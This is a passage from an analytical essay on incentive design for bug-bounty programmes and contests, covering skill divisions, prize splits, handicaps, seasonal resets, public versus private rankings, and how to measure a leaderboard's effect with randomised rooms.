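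Scores fall near the bottom of each new division. Someone just above a cutoff no longer has to stay ahead of the people just below it, who now compete elsewhere, and has little chance of a prize because they are now among the weakest in their group. More divisions therefore give more people a reason to try less hard, and Boudreau and colleagues thought that TopCoder's existing arrangement might be close to the best for a company that wanted to keep both middling and top programmers involved.

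They also varied how two divisions of equal size split the prize money. The table shows the results as the upper division's prize money rises from the same amount as the lower division's to seven times as much.

| | Change in mean score | Change in maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Upper division | +121 | +1,226 |
| Lower division | −73 | −330 |

The mean score across all contributors rises by 24 points. Raising the upper division's maximum by this much through larger prizes alone would require over 66 per cent more money. The change looks attractive if the organiser wants the best possible solution, but it might be a mistake for a platform that relies on its lower division to train future experts.

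These predictions are extrapolated from rooms of 15 to 20 skilled contestants. Those about maximum scores are the least certain, because they depend on the few highest scorers. For the larger rooms, the plausible gain in the maximum ranges from 284 to 552 points. The direction of these effects is a better guide for a bug bounty than their size.

### One prize or several?

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how an organiser should divide £100 between a first and a second prize. He suggested a ratio of three to one, but didn't say what the organiser was trying to achieve. Moldovanu and Sela (2000) took up his question for an organiser who wants the most total effort from people of unequal ability. Their paper, *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, is a draft of the one whose model Boudreau and colleagues later tested.

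In contest theory, the best way to divide a prize fund depends on how the cost of effort grows. If each unit of effort is as hard as the last (linear costs) or easier (concave costs), the whole fund should go to the winner. If each unit is harder than the last (convex costs), several prizes may be better.

A larger first prize makes everyone try harder, especially the most able contributors. Moving money from first prize to second makes the most able ease off, because they lose less if someone beats them, but it makes people of middling or low ability try harder, because they are more likely to finish second than first. Total effort falls if the cost of effort is linear or concave, and rises if it is convex enough. In the convex case, the most able are already working so hard that a change in the prize has little effect on them, while an extra hour is still fairly easy for everyone else.

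In one of Moldovanu and Sela's examples, three contestants have quadratic costs, so doubling effort quadruples its cost. The same effort costs the most able possible contestant half as much as the least able, and every ability in between is equally likely. The best division of the fund is about 63 per cent for first place and 37 per cent for second. The table uses their formulas, with effort scaled so that 100 would cost the least able contestant as much as the whole prize fund.

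| Cost of effort compared with the least able | Effort with one prize | Effort with a 63/37 split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the ablest) | 124 | 93 |
| 60% | 94 | 81 |
| 75% | 55 | 63 |
| 90% | 21 | 39 |
| Average over all abilities | 57 | 60 |

The second prize raises average effort by only about 4 per cent, and the most able contestant works a quarter less. An organiser that wanted the best single finding would therefore keep the single prize. The ratio between the two prizes hardly affects average effort, which is still 59 if the top two share the fund equally.

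Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Effort-Maximizing Contests*, found a similar pattern for contests with many contestants of unequal ability. In their model, an organiser gets the most effort from many prizes of different sizes if effort costs are convex or contestants dislike risk, and from a few very large prizes if effort costs are concave.

The cost curve probably differs between contributors. For someone who hunts bugs after a day's work, the fourth hour of an evening is harder than the first, which favours several prizes. Learning an unfamiliar codebase has the opposite effect because it makes later work easier: the first flaw may take a week to find and the next only a day. A company running automated agents pays roughly the same for each extra hour of computing, so its costs are closer to linear. For many people, extra work must get easier at first and harder later, and *Choosing your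 own luck* notes that the best division of prizes may then lie between the extremes.

### Prizes within a division of equals

Sorting contributors into divisions changes which prizes work best, because they then compete against others of about the same skill. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) analyses contests in which everyone finds the work equally hard. For a wide range of aims, including mixtures of high average quality and high quality at the top, it finds that the best scheme gives nothing to whoever comes last and the same prize to everyone else, except that the winner may get more.

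If the organiser cares only about average quality, the winner should take everything when costs are concave, and everyone except the last should get an equal prize when costs are convex. The second rule makes sense among equals, because anyone might come last, but it would be strange in an unequal field, where most people could avoid last place without trying.

For five equal contestants with quadratic costs, the paper's formulas give the following results, where a quality of 100 would cost a contestant as much as the whole prize fund.

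| Division of the fund | Average quality | Average quality of the best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the winner | 33 | 71 |
| A quarter each to the first four | 44 | 50 |

Equal prizes raise the average entry by nearly a third and lower the best entry by about as much. They might suit a company that wants every part of its software searched, but a developer looking for one severe failure should not use them.

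Some people also feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Ryvkin and Wu (2026), in *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*, studied equally able contestants of this kind, and an organiser that knows their costs are convex but not how steeply they rise. In their model, the chance of a larger prize brings a contestant the expected money minus the expected disappointment. If the difference between the prizes is d and the chance of getting the larger one is P, that chance is worth

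[P − θ × P × (1 − P)] × d

where θ measures how much more losses hurt than gains please. For θ = 3, a 20 per cent chance of an extra $1,000 is worth −$280, so the contestant would rather not have it. People like this may stay out of a contest even though entering is free.

Ryvkin and Wu found that an organiser guarding against the least favourable cost curve should still give equal prizes to everyone except the last-placed contestant, who should get nothing when θ is 1 or less and a smaller prize when it is higher. With five contestants, $10,000 and θ = 3, the formula gives $2,353 to each of the first four and $588 to the last. Even with a prize for last place, each contestant enters only about 90 per cent of the time. The organiser could attract everyone by making the prizes more equal, but entrants would then have less reason to work.

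In both 2026 models the best performance always wins, but bug hunters can also choose between routine work and a risky search for a severe flaw. *Distributional Competition* (2026) finds that when contestants choose how much risk to take, as in *Choosing your own luck*, giving the whole fund to the winner produces the highest expected output for a broad class of costs. Equal prizes are therefore easier to justify for a thorough review with a fixed checklist than for an open-ended hunt.

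### Handicaps, newcomer boards, resets and prizes for improvement

An organiser can help weaker contributors instead of separating them from stronger ones. Boudreau and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Schotter and Weigelt in which reducing the differences in people's cost of effort made them try harder, as theory predicts.

A handicap adds points to a weaker contributor's score. If the testers with skills of 0 and 30 compete, a head start of 25 points for the weaker one reduces the gap to 5. Both then have 88 per cent of the incentive that equally skilled testers would have, up from 1 per cent. Unlike a division, a handicap works even when nobody of similar skill is available. But the weaker tester can win with a much worse result, so the ranking no longer shows who found most. An organiser could use adjusted scores to award prizes and unadjusted ones to choose people for private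 work. The organiser also needs a good estimate of the skill gap, since a head start of 60 points would only give the weaker tester the 30-point advantage that the stronger one had.

Newcomer boards, such as HackerOne's Up and Comers board, are simpler to run because they need no estimate of skill. But HackerOne's board doesn't protect beginners from experienced people who have just joined from another platform. Someone who has been near the top for 90 days also moves abruptly to a main board, where they may rank in the thousands.

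Seasonal resets return everyone's score to zero, which, like a rolling leaderboard, removes early leads but leaves differences in skill. Suppose one contributor averages 100 points a month and another averages 50, and the difference in their luck over a three-month season has a standard deviation of 40 points. The second contributor has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of finishing ahead. In a one-week season, the chance is 15 per cent, because luck averages out less over a short period.

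Short seasons also have drawbacks. A weekly winner may owe more to luck than to skill, and a contributor who needs a month to find a severe flaw will score nothing in most weeks. Splitting the same prize fund into thirteen weekly prizes also leaves equally skilled contributors with only 28 per cent of the original incentive. An extra point is more likely to decide a weekly contest, but the much smaller prize outweighs this. An organiser could keep a long season for established contributors and run short ones for beginners.

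Prizes for improvement compare people with their own past results, so even someone at the bottom of the ranking can win. But if an organiser pays $10 for each point above a contributor's previous score, someone who scores 100 every season earns nothing after the first, while someone who alternates between 0 and 200 earns $2,000 every second season. Averaging several past seasons doesn't solve this, because a point earned today still raises the standard for later seasons, only more gradually.

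Comparing people with their personal best removes the reason to do badly. But one lucky season can set a standard that the contributor never reaches again, and people already at their peak have nothing to gain. Such a prize probably suits beginners, who usually have the most room to improve.

### Getting into an easier division

Divisions give people a reason to appear weaker than they are. In the four-tester example, the tester with a skill of 30 can expect to win $386 against the tester with a skill of 35. After subtracting $194 worth of effort, the net gain is $192. If that tester could drop into the lower division and face the tester with a skill of 5, they would win 99 per cent of the time and make about $1,242 with almost no effort. To get there, they would give up only the $192 by deliberately losing for a season.

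Smaller prizes in the lower division reduce the temptation, but to remove it in this example, the prize would have to fall to about $193, which would cut the weaker pair's effort by 85 per cent. Even with the seven-to-one split of prize money from the TopCoder simulations, the tester would still make more in the lower division, about $310 compared with $82 in the upper one.

Boudreau and colleagues saw no reason for TopCoder's contestants to lose on purpose, because low ratings brought no awards or opportunities. A programme that adds prizes for its lower division gives contributors a reason to do so. Making promotion quick and demotion slow is a better remedy than cutting those prizes. For example, the organiser could place people by their best result of the past two years, so that one bad season wouldn't move them down. Someone whose time or skill has really declined could ask for a review.

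Deliberately underperforming in a programming contest mainly harms the other contestants, but in a bug bounty it can leave real flaws unreported. Paying per finding offers some protection, because few people would give up a $5,000 payment for a high-severity flaw to improve their chances of a small divisional prize. The danger is greater in a competition that pays only by rank, where a contributor who withholds a finding loses only their place in the ranking.

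A contributor with two accounts can keep a strong record on one and use the other to win beginners' prizes. Identity checks such as HackerOne's make this harder, but don't stop an expert from passing findings to a friend with a new account. Companies can also register more than one entity or run copies of the same agent under different names. An organiser can look for accounts that submit unusually similar work, and can review the winners' findings before paying divisional prizes.

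Some people end up in the wrong division by accident. TopCoder placed all newcomers in its lower division until they had a rating, so a strong programmer's first rivals would have been much weaker. Suppose an organiser instead runs one qualifying event for everyone and sets the cutoff between divisions at 17.5 points, halfway between the two pairs in the example. If effort doesn't vary, a newcomer with a skill of 30 has a 4 per cent chance of being placed in the lower division. A newcomer with a skill of 20 has a 36 per cent chance, which falls to 24 per cent after four events and 8 per cent after sixteen.

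One event is therefore enough to identify most people who clearly belong in the upper division. Mistakes near the cutoff take much longer to correct, but they do less harm in a large programme, where someone near the cutoff will have rivals of similar skill in either division.

Automated agents are harder to place, because a new model can suddenly make an agent much stronger while its rating still reflects the old one. HackerOne's separate lists for AI-powered collectives don't solve this, because weaker companies still compete against the upgraded agent. An organiser could require agents to requalify after a major upgrade. In an event with several waves, it could also reassign entrants after the first wave and pay newcomers' prizes for that wave from a separate fund, so that a misplaced expert doesn't take money from beginners.

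## Deciding whether to publish the ranks

A contributor who moves from 40th to 20th on Google's earnings leaderboard gets no extra money for the move. They may still enjoy the higher place, learn something about their ability from it or impress an employer with it. On HackerOne's 90-day board, a higher rank also improves the chance of an invitation, so these effects are combined with a material reward. To isolate the effect of seeing a rank, researchers look for cases where people learn how they compare with others while their pay rules stay the same.

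### Why a rank matters without a prize

Some people simply like being ahead. *How do one's peers on a leaderboard affect oneself?* (Leung, 2018) describes a study by Tran and Zeckhauser in which students who learned their ranks on practice tests did better on the final test, even though they couldn't reliably prove their ranks to anyone else.

Contributors also learn from a rank how good they are compared with others. Suppose a contributor could earn $300 elsewhere in the next fortnight and thinks they have a 20 per cent chance of finding a $1,000 flaw in this programme. They would leave, because the search is worth only $200 on average. If they then learn that they rank in the top tenth for this type of flaw, they might raise their estimate to 40 per cent and stay. A low rank can have the opposite effect and lead a contributor to leave. Leaving isn't necessarily a mistake, and the contributor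 may do more good on another company's software.

Employers and clients can learn from a rank too, but only if they can see it. XBOW wanted first place on HackerOne largely as proof to show customers, so a private rank would have been almost useless to it. This incentive is probably strongest for people who can't point to a degree or a well-known employer.

Publication also lets colleagues and friends see the result, which can change behaviour by itself. Leung cites Mas and Moretti's study of supermarket cashiers, in which a cashier's effort rose with the productivity of co-workers who could see her, but not of those who couldn't.

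### How finely to divide the ranks

An organiser that wants to motivate people through status has to decide how finely to rank them. It can give everyone a separate place, sort them into bands, or name only the winner. *Contests for Status* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2007) analyses this choice for contestants who differ in ability and, in the basic version, compete only for position.

Each contestant knows their own ability, a, and pays a cost of e/a for an effort of e, so effort is cheaper for abler people. More effort always means a higher rank. The organiser divides the ranks into classes, and each person cares about how many people are in the classes below and above theirs:

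status = people in lower classes − people in higher classes

With ten contributors and a complete ranking, first place gives a status of 9, second place 7 and last place −9. If the organiser names only the winner, the winner still gets 9 and the others get −1 each. Status always adds up to zero, so the organiser can only move it between people. Moving it can still change total effort, because how hard people find the work depends on their ability.

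The equilibrium gives a fairly simple formula for the effort that each boundary between two classes produces:

effort from a boundary = jump in status × number of people above it × expected ability of the best person below it

The people above a boundary between ranks have to work hard enough that the best person below it doesn't find it worthwhile to overtake them. If there are ten people with abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the organiser names only the winner, the jump at the single boundary is 10. The second-best person has an expected ability of 9/11, so total effort is 8.2. A complete ranking has nine boundaries with a jump of 2 at each, and total effort is 30.

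The table compares several ways of dividing ten contributors, with the effort from a complete ranking set at 100 in each column. In the last column, exceptional ability is rare. Someone better than 94 per cent of potential contributors is only about half as able as the best possible contributor, and someone in the middle has almost no ability.

| What the organiser distinguishes | Total effort, ability spread evenly | Total effort, exceptional ability rare |
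|---|---|---|
| Every place | 100 | 100 |
| Top five from the rest | 76 | 14 |
| Top three from the rest | 64 | 87 |
| Winner from the rest | 27 | 197 |

When ability is spread evenly, naming only the winner wastes most of the contributors' desire for status. When exceptional ability is rare, the same rule nearly doubles total effort, because most contributors would have done little anyway and the rule concentrates status on first place, the one rank that two able people are likely to compete for.

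Moldovanu and colleagues proved more general versions of both results. Giving everyone a separate rank is best if the distribution of ability has an increasing failure rate. The failure rate at a given level of ability is the density of people at that level divided by the share of people above it, so an increasing rate means that people quickly become scarce at high levels of ability. If the distribution is concave enough, with many weak contestants and a few outstanding ones, it is best to put the winner in one class and everyone else in another. Whatever the distribution, the best design has only one person in the top class. Under an increasing failure rate, the best division into two classes still produces at least half the effort of the best design, which may be enough if fine distinctions are hard to make.

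They also considered contests where status comes only from winning a larger money prize than others, and where people can refuse to compete. The best design then has one top prize and pays everyone else just enough to keep them in the contest.

In the basic model, nobody can escape low status by leaving, but a real contributor could quit to avoid last place, which is worth −9 in the complete ranking. The model also leaves out luck. Moldovanu and colleagues took their measure of status from a paper by Dubey and Geanakoplos, in which luck affects exam results. That paper found that students who care about status may work harder for broad grades such as A to D than for exact marks. Similarly, if luck decides who places 212th and who places 213th on a leaderboard, publishing that distinction may not motivate anyone.

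### What happened when people learned how they compared

The evidence from real schools and workplaces is mixed. One of the most favourable results comes from *The Importance of Relative Performance Feedback Information* (2010), by Azmat and Iriberri. For one year, a high school showed students how far they were above or below the class average, though their grades still depended on their own work. Grades rose by 5 per cent, with gains at all levels of ability, and the effect disappeared once the school stopped giving the information. The students also did better in externally marked national exams, so generous marking by their teachers doesn't explain the result.

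In *Rank Incentives* (2012), Iwan Barankay reported a three-year randomised experiment with 1,754 furniture salespeople who earned commission on their own sales. All of them knew their ranks before the experiment. When some stopped receiving their ranks, their sales rose by 11 per cent. Only men's performance changed. The effect was larger where salespeople could switch between brands, because those who ranked lower than they expected for one brand put their effort into others.

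Barankay's *Rankings and Social Tournaments* also studied people doing paid tasks online. Rank had no effect on their present or future pay, but workers who learned their rank were less likely to return for more work than those who didn't, and less productive if they returned. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Ranking employees*, Barankay suggested that people at the top see no reason to try harder, while those far behind get discouraged and give up.

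A plausible reason that comparison helped the students and not the workers is that the workers were free to leave, though the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. A student who learns that they are below average in mathematics still has to attend the class and sit the exam, but a salesperson can sell a different brand and an online worker can choose not to come back. The school also showed students their distance from an average, which many of them could hope to reach, whereas someone ranked 900th out of 1,000 seems to have much further to go. Bug hunters are more like the online workers on both points, so Barankay's results are a better guide to an ordinary bounty programme than the school's. A two-day event that contributors have travelled to attend would be closer to the classroom.

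Barankay's salespeople learned their ranks privately, so publicity can't explain why the information did harm. Ashraf (2021) tested what publicity adds in a long field experiment at a sweater factory, where some workers received their ranks privately and others publicly. Private ranks had no effect on average productivity. Public ranks reduced it, because workers who had been outperforming their friends slowed down, but only when co-workers could see the ranks. Unlike people who show the discouragement effect, these workers held back because they were ahead, and they seem to have cared more about fitting in than about appearing productive.

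Bug hunters rarely work alongside their rivals, so most probably feel less of this kind of pressure. It could matter in a small team, a university club or a national group whose members know one another. A platform's country leaderboard might motivate someone who wants to represent their country, but it might embarrass someone who keeps outranking the friend who taught them.

### Who responds at the top and the bottom

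An average effect can hide opposite responses. *Relative feedback increases disparities in effort and performance in crowdsourcing contests* (Tsvetkova et al., 2022) compared two kinds of programming contest on TopCoder. The platform scored submitted code on an absolute scale in one kind and against other people's submissions in the other.

In a hypothetical task that rewards faster programs, an absolute scale might always give 50 points to a program that takes 100 seconds. A relative scale could instead divide the best program's time by this program's time and multiply by 100. The program would then earn 80 points while the best program takes 80 seconds, but only 50 once somebody produces one that takes 50 seconds. Its author would lose 30 points even though the program is no slower than before.

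Tsvetkova and colleagues found that under relative scoring, top performers put in more effort and got better results, while bottom performers put in less effort and became less engaged. The study was a quasi-experiment, which means the researchers didn't assign the scoring rules at random, so differences between the contests could account for some of the gap. It also tested a scoring rule, not the publication of a list. It is still relevant to HackerOne's 90-day board, where scores also depend partly on how others do.

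The pattern at the top doesn't always hold. Leung cites a laboratory experiment by Gill and colleagues in which people worked hardest when they ranked near the top or the bottom and least around the middle. Leung also cites Genakos and Pagliero, who found that professional weightlifters underperformed when ranked closer to the top. But a weightlifter near first place may be trying just as hard and fail because of pressure.

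Public recognition can also change how much risk people take. In *Killer Incentives* (2022), Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues studied records of more than 5,000 German fighter pilots in the Second World War. When the armed forces' daily bulletin praised a pilot, his former squadron peers shot down more aircraft, and more of them died. The best pilots scored more victories without dying more often, while average pilots scored only a few more and died at a significantly higher rate.

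Recognizing one person can evidently motivate others who knew him. But fighter pilots could not choose another employer, and the bulletin reached a whole country at war. For a bug hunter, comparable risks would be spending a month looking for one severe flaw, sending a doubtful report or testing a system beyond the permitted scope. A platform that celebrates only spectacular finds could encourage less skilled contributors to take these risks. To detect this, it could check whether invalid and out-of-scope reports from average contributors rise after a prominent award.

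People who are behind may also take less care over their work. In the experiment reported in *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024), participants whose scores were further from the highest in their group tended to gather less evidence when rewards were competitive, although the results were noisy. If bug hunters respond the same way, showing them how far behind the leader they are could make their reports less thorough as well as less frequent.

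### Rankings and helping others

Contributors often work together and teach one another, so individual effort isn't all that matters. *In It to Win It* (Chun, Sherf and Slepian, 2023) found that evaluating people by comparing them with others strengthened their belief that one person can succeed only at someone else's expense. This happened even among people who were told they had performed well, so an organiser can't avoid it by showing only flattering comparisons.

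*The impact of social status on the formation of collaborative ties* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants chose their collaborators, and one person's effort also benefited others. Feedback on relative performance reduced their effort. Most of the earlier studies it reviews concern people working alone. Some found that feedback increased effort even under fixed wages, while others found sabotage between competitors.

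Bug hunting includes both individual work, such as searching alone for a bug and keeping the bounty, and work that benefits many others, such as explaining a new technique. A public ranking is therefore riskier for a programme that relies on joint projects or shared tools, as a lot of AI safety research does, than for one that just wants more individual reports.

### What bug hunters say they want

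None of the experiments above involved bug hunters. Akgul and colleagues did survey and interview bug hunters, and although they didn't test a leaderboard, their results show how reputation compares with contributors' other motives. In a first survey, 56 contributors listed the benefits of bug hunting in their own words. In a second, 159 people rated the benefits on the resulting list. Akgul and colleagues used these ratings to estimate a "worth" for each benefit. The chance that a contributor prefers one benefit to another is the first benefit's worth divided by the sum of both worths.

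Learning has a worth of 0.170 and reputation has a worth of 0.048, so the calculation gives 0.170/(0.170 + 0.048), or 78 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for the other benefits.

| Benefit | Listed it unprompted, out of 56 | Chance of preferring it to reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 42 | 80% |
| Learning | 32 | 78% |
| Enjoyment | 20 | 74% |
| Protection from legal action | 4 | 71% |
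| Flexible work | 16 | 66% |
| Career opportunities | 11 | 65% |
| Community | 3 | 60% |
| Improving security for others | 5 | 56% |
| Merchandise and other non-monetary rewards | 4 | 21% |

Fourteen people listed reputation unprompted, more than listed career opportunities or legal protection, but both ranked higher than reputation in the second survey. Akgul and colleagues suspect that reputation is very visible in bug bounties but less beneficial than other things. People may mention it because they see it on every profile.

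The categories overlap, which probably makes reputation look less important than it is. Akgul and colleagues defined reputation to include earning platform points and building a following, but counted relationships with potential employers under career opportunities. Someone who wants a high rank to get a job might therefore rate careers high and reputation low. Five of the 24 interviewees said that reputation helped them get private invitations, and one tried to "stay up high enough" to keep receiving them. Most people in the second survey had probably already published a report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd, and only 12 of the 159 earned $75,000 or more a year from bounties. An average across them is weak evidence about the few people who compete for first place. It also leaves out anyone who tried bug hunting, disliked being ranked and left. People also don't always know what motivates them.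 Leung cites a study in which users of an app with game-like features reported about the same engagement as users of a plain version, although their actual activity differed.

Learning motivated contributors almost as much as money did, and a platform can support learning without ranking anyone. Contributors rated access to published vulnerability reports as one of the most useful features a platform provides. An organiser with a month of engineering time might motivate contributors more by publishing fixed flaws, with an explanation of how someone found each one, than by adding another leaderboard.

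### Full lists and top names

A complete public list gives everyone a position and lets outsiders check any contributor's record. It probably helps people near the top most, since they gain status and something to show employers. People far down the list are the most likely to lose interest, especially if they can leave unnoticed. A contributor in the middle might enjoy passing a friend, or might hold back to avoid it.

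Naming only the top contributors spares everyone else a public low rank, but it gives them little to aim for. Suppose a platform has 5,000 active contributors whose abilities are spread evenly, and the organiser ranks and names only the top 100. In the model by Moldovanu and colleagues, the desire for status then produces only about 6 per cent as much effort as it would under a complete ranking. A short list compares much better with a complete ranking if exceptional ability is rare. It suits an organiser that mainly wants experts to find severe flaws. An organiser that depends on many moderate contributors would need something else for the other 4,900, such as bands or fixed milestones.

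### Nearby rivals and pseudonyms

An organiser can instead show each contributor only the few people ranked just above and below them. Someone in 400th place may not care about the leader, but if the person in 399th is ten points ahead on HackerOne's scale, one valid low-severity report with a bounty is enough to overtake them. This should help people of middling skill most, though fewer people will see the leaders' ranks.

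Leung's field experiment on MovieLens, a website that recommends films, tested how the choice of rivals affects users. They earned one point for rating or tagging a film, or three if the film was obscure. After two weeks, about 1,700 users received an email introducing a leaderboard, which showed each user only their own group, under invented names. Leung randomly assigned users to groups of 10, 20 or 50, taking account of how active they had been. The groups also differed in average activity and in how far apart their members' scores were.

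Group size by itself made no difference to how much people contributed, but it changed the effect of the other two features.

| Change in the group | Contributions in small groups | Contributions in large groups |
|---|---|---|
| Scores further apart | Fell | Rose |
| Higher average score | Rose | Fell |

Leung's explanation for the first row is that people in a small group compare themselves with the leader, so a large gap demoralises them. In a large group, the leader is harder to see, so people compare themselves with those ranked near them, and a slightly larger gap may motivate them. A survey after the experiment supported the idea that people in small and large groups compared themselves with different people.

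An organiser could therefore try showing each contributor only the rivals ranked near them on a long list, and avoid small boards where one leader is far ahead. The details may not carry over from film rating to bug hunting. Rating a film takes seconds, so a user can close a gap in one evening, but a bug hunter might need a month to close a gap of one severe flaw.

Pseudonyms let people compete without telling friends or employers how they did. They should help beginners who fear embarrassment, and people like Ashraf's workers who don't want to be seen beating their friends. MovieLens gave its users invented names that meant nothing elsewhere, whereas a bug hunter's handle builds up a history that platforms and other contributors recognise. A lasting handle therefore preserves most of the status of a high rank, and its owner can reveal it to an employer after a good year. Giving out new names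 for each event would lose that benefit, but it would also stop famous names from scaring off rivals.

### Private ranks and opting in

If ranks are private, contributors still learn how they compare, but their friends and rivals don't see the result. Those who rank higher than they expected are likely to gain motivation and those who rank lower may lose it, so the average effect could be close to zero, as it was at Ashraf's factory. Contributors who want to impress an employer can't use their rank to do so unless they are allowed to share it.

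Adding a target may help. Some of Barankay's furniture salespeople learned both their rank and the sales they would need to reach the top 10, 25 or 50 per cent. They did better than people who saw only their rank, but not significantly better than people who received no information, so the targets apparently offset the harm from showing ranks. This suggests that a bug-bounty organiser who shows contributors their rank should also tell them how many points they need to reach the next band.

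Lim (2025) found in *To Each Their Own* that 15 per cent of workers strictly preferred to avoid information about their peers because of the stress, and that it didn't make them more productive. Tailoring the timing of the information to different types of worker improved welfare by up to 48 per cent compared with one policy for everyone.

*Gender differences in aversion to social comparison feedback* (Qiu and Kesebir, 2026) reports six pre-registered studies in which women found feedback comparing them with others more unpleasant and worrying than men did. The difference remained after controlling for actual and expected performance. Women were also less competitive on average, and more concerned that comparisons would harm their relationships. Bug hunters are already overwhelmingly male. In the second survey by Akgul and colleagues, 147 of the 159 people were men and two were women. Compulsory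 public ranks could make it harder to recruit women, though these studies don't show how many have stayed away because of ranks.

Letting contributors opt in protects people who dislike comparison and keeps the board for those who enjoy it. But if successful people are more likely to join, everyone else on the board looks worse than they would in a full ranking. Suppose a platform has 1,000 active contributors, and 80 per cent of the top hundred opt in but only 20 per cent of the others. The board then has 260 names. Someone who ranks 500th on the whole platform, in the middle, appears at about 160th on the board, in the bottom half. The organiser can avoid this by calculating ranks from everyone's scores and hiding the names of those who haven't agreed to appear.

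## Testing whether a ranking works

If the ten highest-ranked contributors on a platform find five times as many severe flaws as the next ninety combined, they may be working harder to keep their places, or they may be better at the work and would have found as many without a ranking. Comparing high ranks with low ones can't settle this, because the platform calculates ranks from findings, so the people at the top would have more findings even if nobody looked at the ranking. To learn whether the ranking adds effort, the organiser has to estimate what the same people would have done without it.

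### Falls from the top and rises from the bottom

Following people over time brings a different problem. Suppose scores average 100 points in every season, their spread stays the same, and the correlation between a person's scores in consecutive seasons is 0.6. The usual prediction, which *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* (2026) illustrates with the heights of parents and children, is then

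next score = average + correlation × (this score − average)

Someone who scored 180 this season can expect to score 148 next season, and someone who scored 40 can expect to score 64. An organiser who introduced a ranking between the two seasons might conclude that it made high scorers complacent and encouraged low scorers, even if everyone worked as hard as before.

This pattern is regression to the mean. A very high score usually comes partly from good luck, which is unlikely to be as good next time. *Implementation Science Workshop* mentions the "*Sports Illustrated* cover jinx", in which athletes who make the cover after a great start to the season then play less well. The pattern also holds backwards in time. In the example, people who scored 180 in the second season averaged 148 in the first, and a ranking introduced later can't have caused that.

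*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends checking for the pattern in periods without any intervention, or in a control group. If the top contributors' scores also fell by about 32 points between two seasons before the ranking existed, the later fall is no evidence of coasting. An organiser can also sort people by their spring scores and measure the change from summer to autumn, which is a fairer test of a ranking introduced between those two seasons. People who scored 180 in spring should average about 148 in both summer and autumn if their skill stays the same and their luck is independent each season.

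However, regression to the mean doesn't fully explain anyone's decline. *Scientific Misunderstanding* (2026) cites the objection that saying scores changed "because of regression" adds no information about why they changed. One leader may have had an easy target last season, and another may have stopped trying.

### What to record

The organiser should group contributors by the skill they had before the ranking began and track each group separately, because an average can hide opposite responses among the groups. Wang and colleagues similarly separated veterans from newcomers when they studied Google's higher rewards.

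The return rate is the share of people active in one period who take part again in the next. It should include everyone who started, even those who never had a report accepted. Hours worked are harder to measure. An organiser who hosts the target can log active sessions. Others can count the days each person submitted something, or ask people to estimate their hours.

The valid share shows how much checking the reports require. The number of distinct findings counts each flaw once, however many people report it, so it is the closest measure of what the client gained. The organiser should also record the severity of each finding and count duplicates separately, since a rising share of duplicates suggests that too many people are searching the same places. Coverage is the share of the target that somebody has tested. For a hosted AI model, that could be the share of scenarios that anyone has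 attempted. For ordinary software, the organiser can estimate it roughly from server logs or planted flaws.

| Failure | Pattern in the records | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The middle leaves | The return rate falls most among people of middling earlier skill, and coverage shrinks | A rival programme has opened |
| Volume replaces severity | Valid reports rise, severe findings fall, and duplicates take a larger share | A new tool makes minor flaws easy to find |
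| The leaders coast | Hours and distinct findings fall among the most skilled once they are far ahead | Regression to the mean |

The average score among active contributors can rise while a programme gets worse. Suppose 20 people score 100 points each and 80 score 20 each, for an average of 36. If half of the weaker group leaves, the average rises to about 47, but the total falls from 3,600 points to 2,800.

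The causes in the last column would also affect people who had no ranking, so a control group can rule them out. But it is hard to find a control group that the ranking doesn't affect.

### When one contributor's treatment changes another's result

Suppose an organiser shows a leaderboard to a random half of its contributors and hides it from the others. The software has 100 flaws that somebody will eventually find, and only the first report of each one counts. Without the board, each half would get credit for 50. If the board makes people search 20 per cent faster, the half that sees it gets about 55 and the other half about 45. The client receives the same 100 flaws whether none, half or all of the contributors see the board, but it receives them sooner when the board is shown. An organiser who compares the two halves could therefore wrongly conclude that the board increased total findings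 by a fifth.

This is interference, which occurs when treating one person changes another's result. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) measured it in an Airbnb pricing experiment by comparing the results when sellers were assigned to a new fee individually or in clusters. A 2020 draft of the paper estimated that interference accounted for about a third of the effect found with individual assignment.

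Interference can also hide a leaderboard's effect, because people in the half without one may see it on a friend's screen and start competing. Hemming and Taljaard (2023) explain in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* that such contamination makes a treatment look weaker than it is.

*Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) describes two common remedies for interference, which are assigning whole groups to a treatment and turning the treatment on and off over time. Many platforms still assign people individually, partly because it is easier and gives less variable estimates. In simulations, *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) found that assigning clusters greatly reduced the bias from interference but made the estimates much less precise.

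### Assigning whole rooms

In a contest, the natural group is a room of people who compete only with one another, like the TopCoder rooms that Boudreau and colleagues studied. An organiser can give some rooms a leaderboard and others none. Rooms work well in AI red teaming because one person's success doesn't stop anyone else from breaking the same model. In a bug bounty, the organiser would have to judge duplicates separately within each room and pay for the same flaw more than once. Otherwise people in a faster room could claim flaws before people in a slower one, and one room's leaderboard could again affect another room's results.

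People should register before the organiser assigns the rooms. If they know which rooms have a leaderboard, those who enjoy competition will choose them. The analysis should include everyone assigned to a room, whether or not they took part.

In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) ran this kind of experiment on the competition site Kaggle. They recruited 220 students, randomly assigned them to 44 contests of five people, and gave half the contests a live leaderboard. Everyone had ten days to solve the same simple prediction problem and could submit up to ten attempts a day. The most accurate person in each contest won a $50 gift card.

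Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with eight in those without one. Their best scores were also higher, by 30 per cent of the average best score. Lemus and Marshall treated each contest, not each student, as one observation. They reshuffled the labels "leaderboard" and "no leaderboard" 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce such large differences. Differences this large appeared in 1.4 per cent of the reshuffles for the best score and almost never for submissions.

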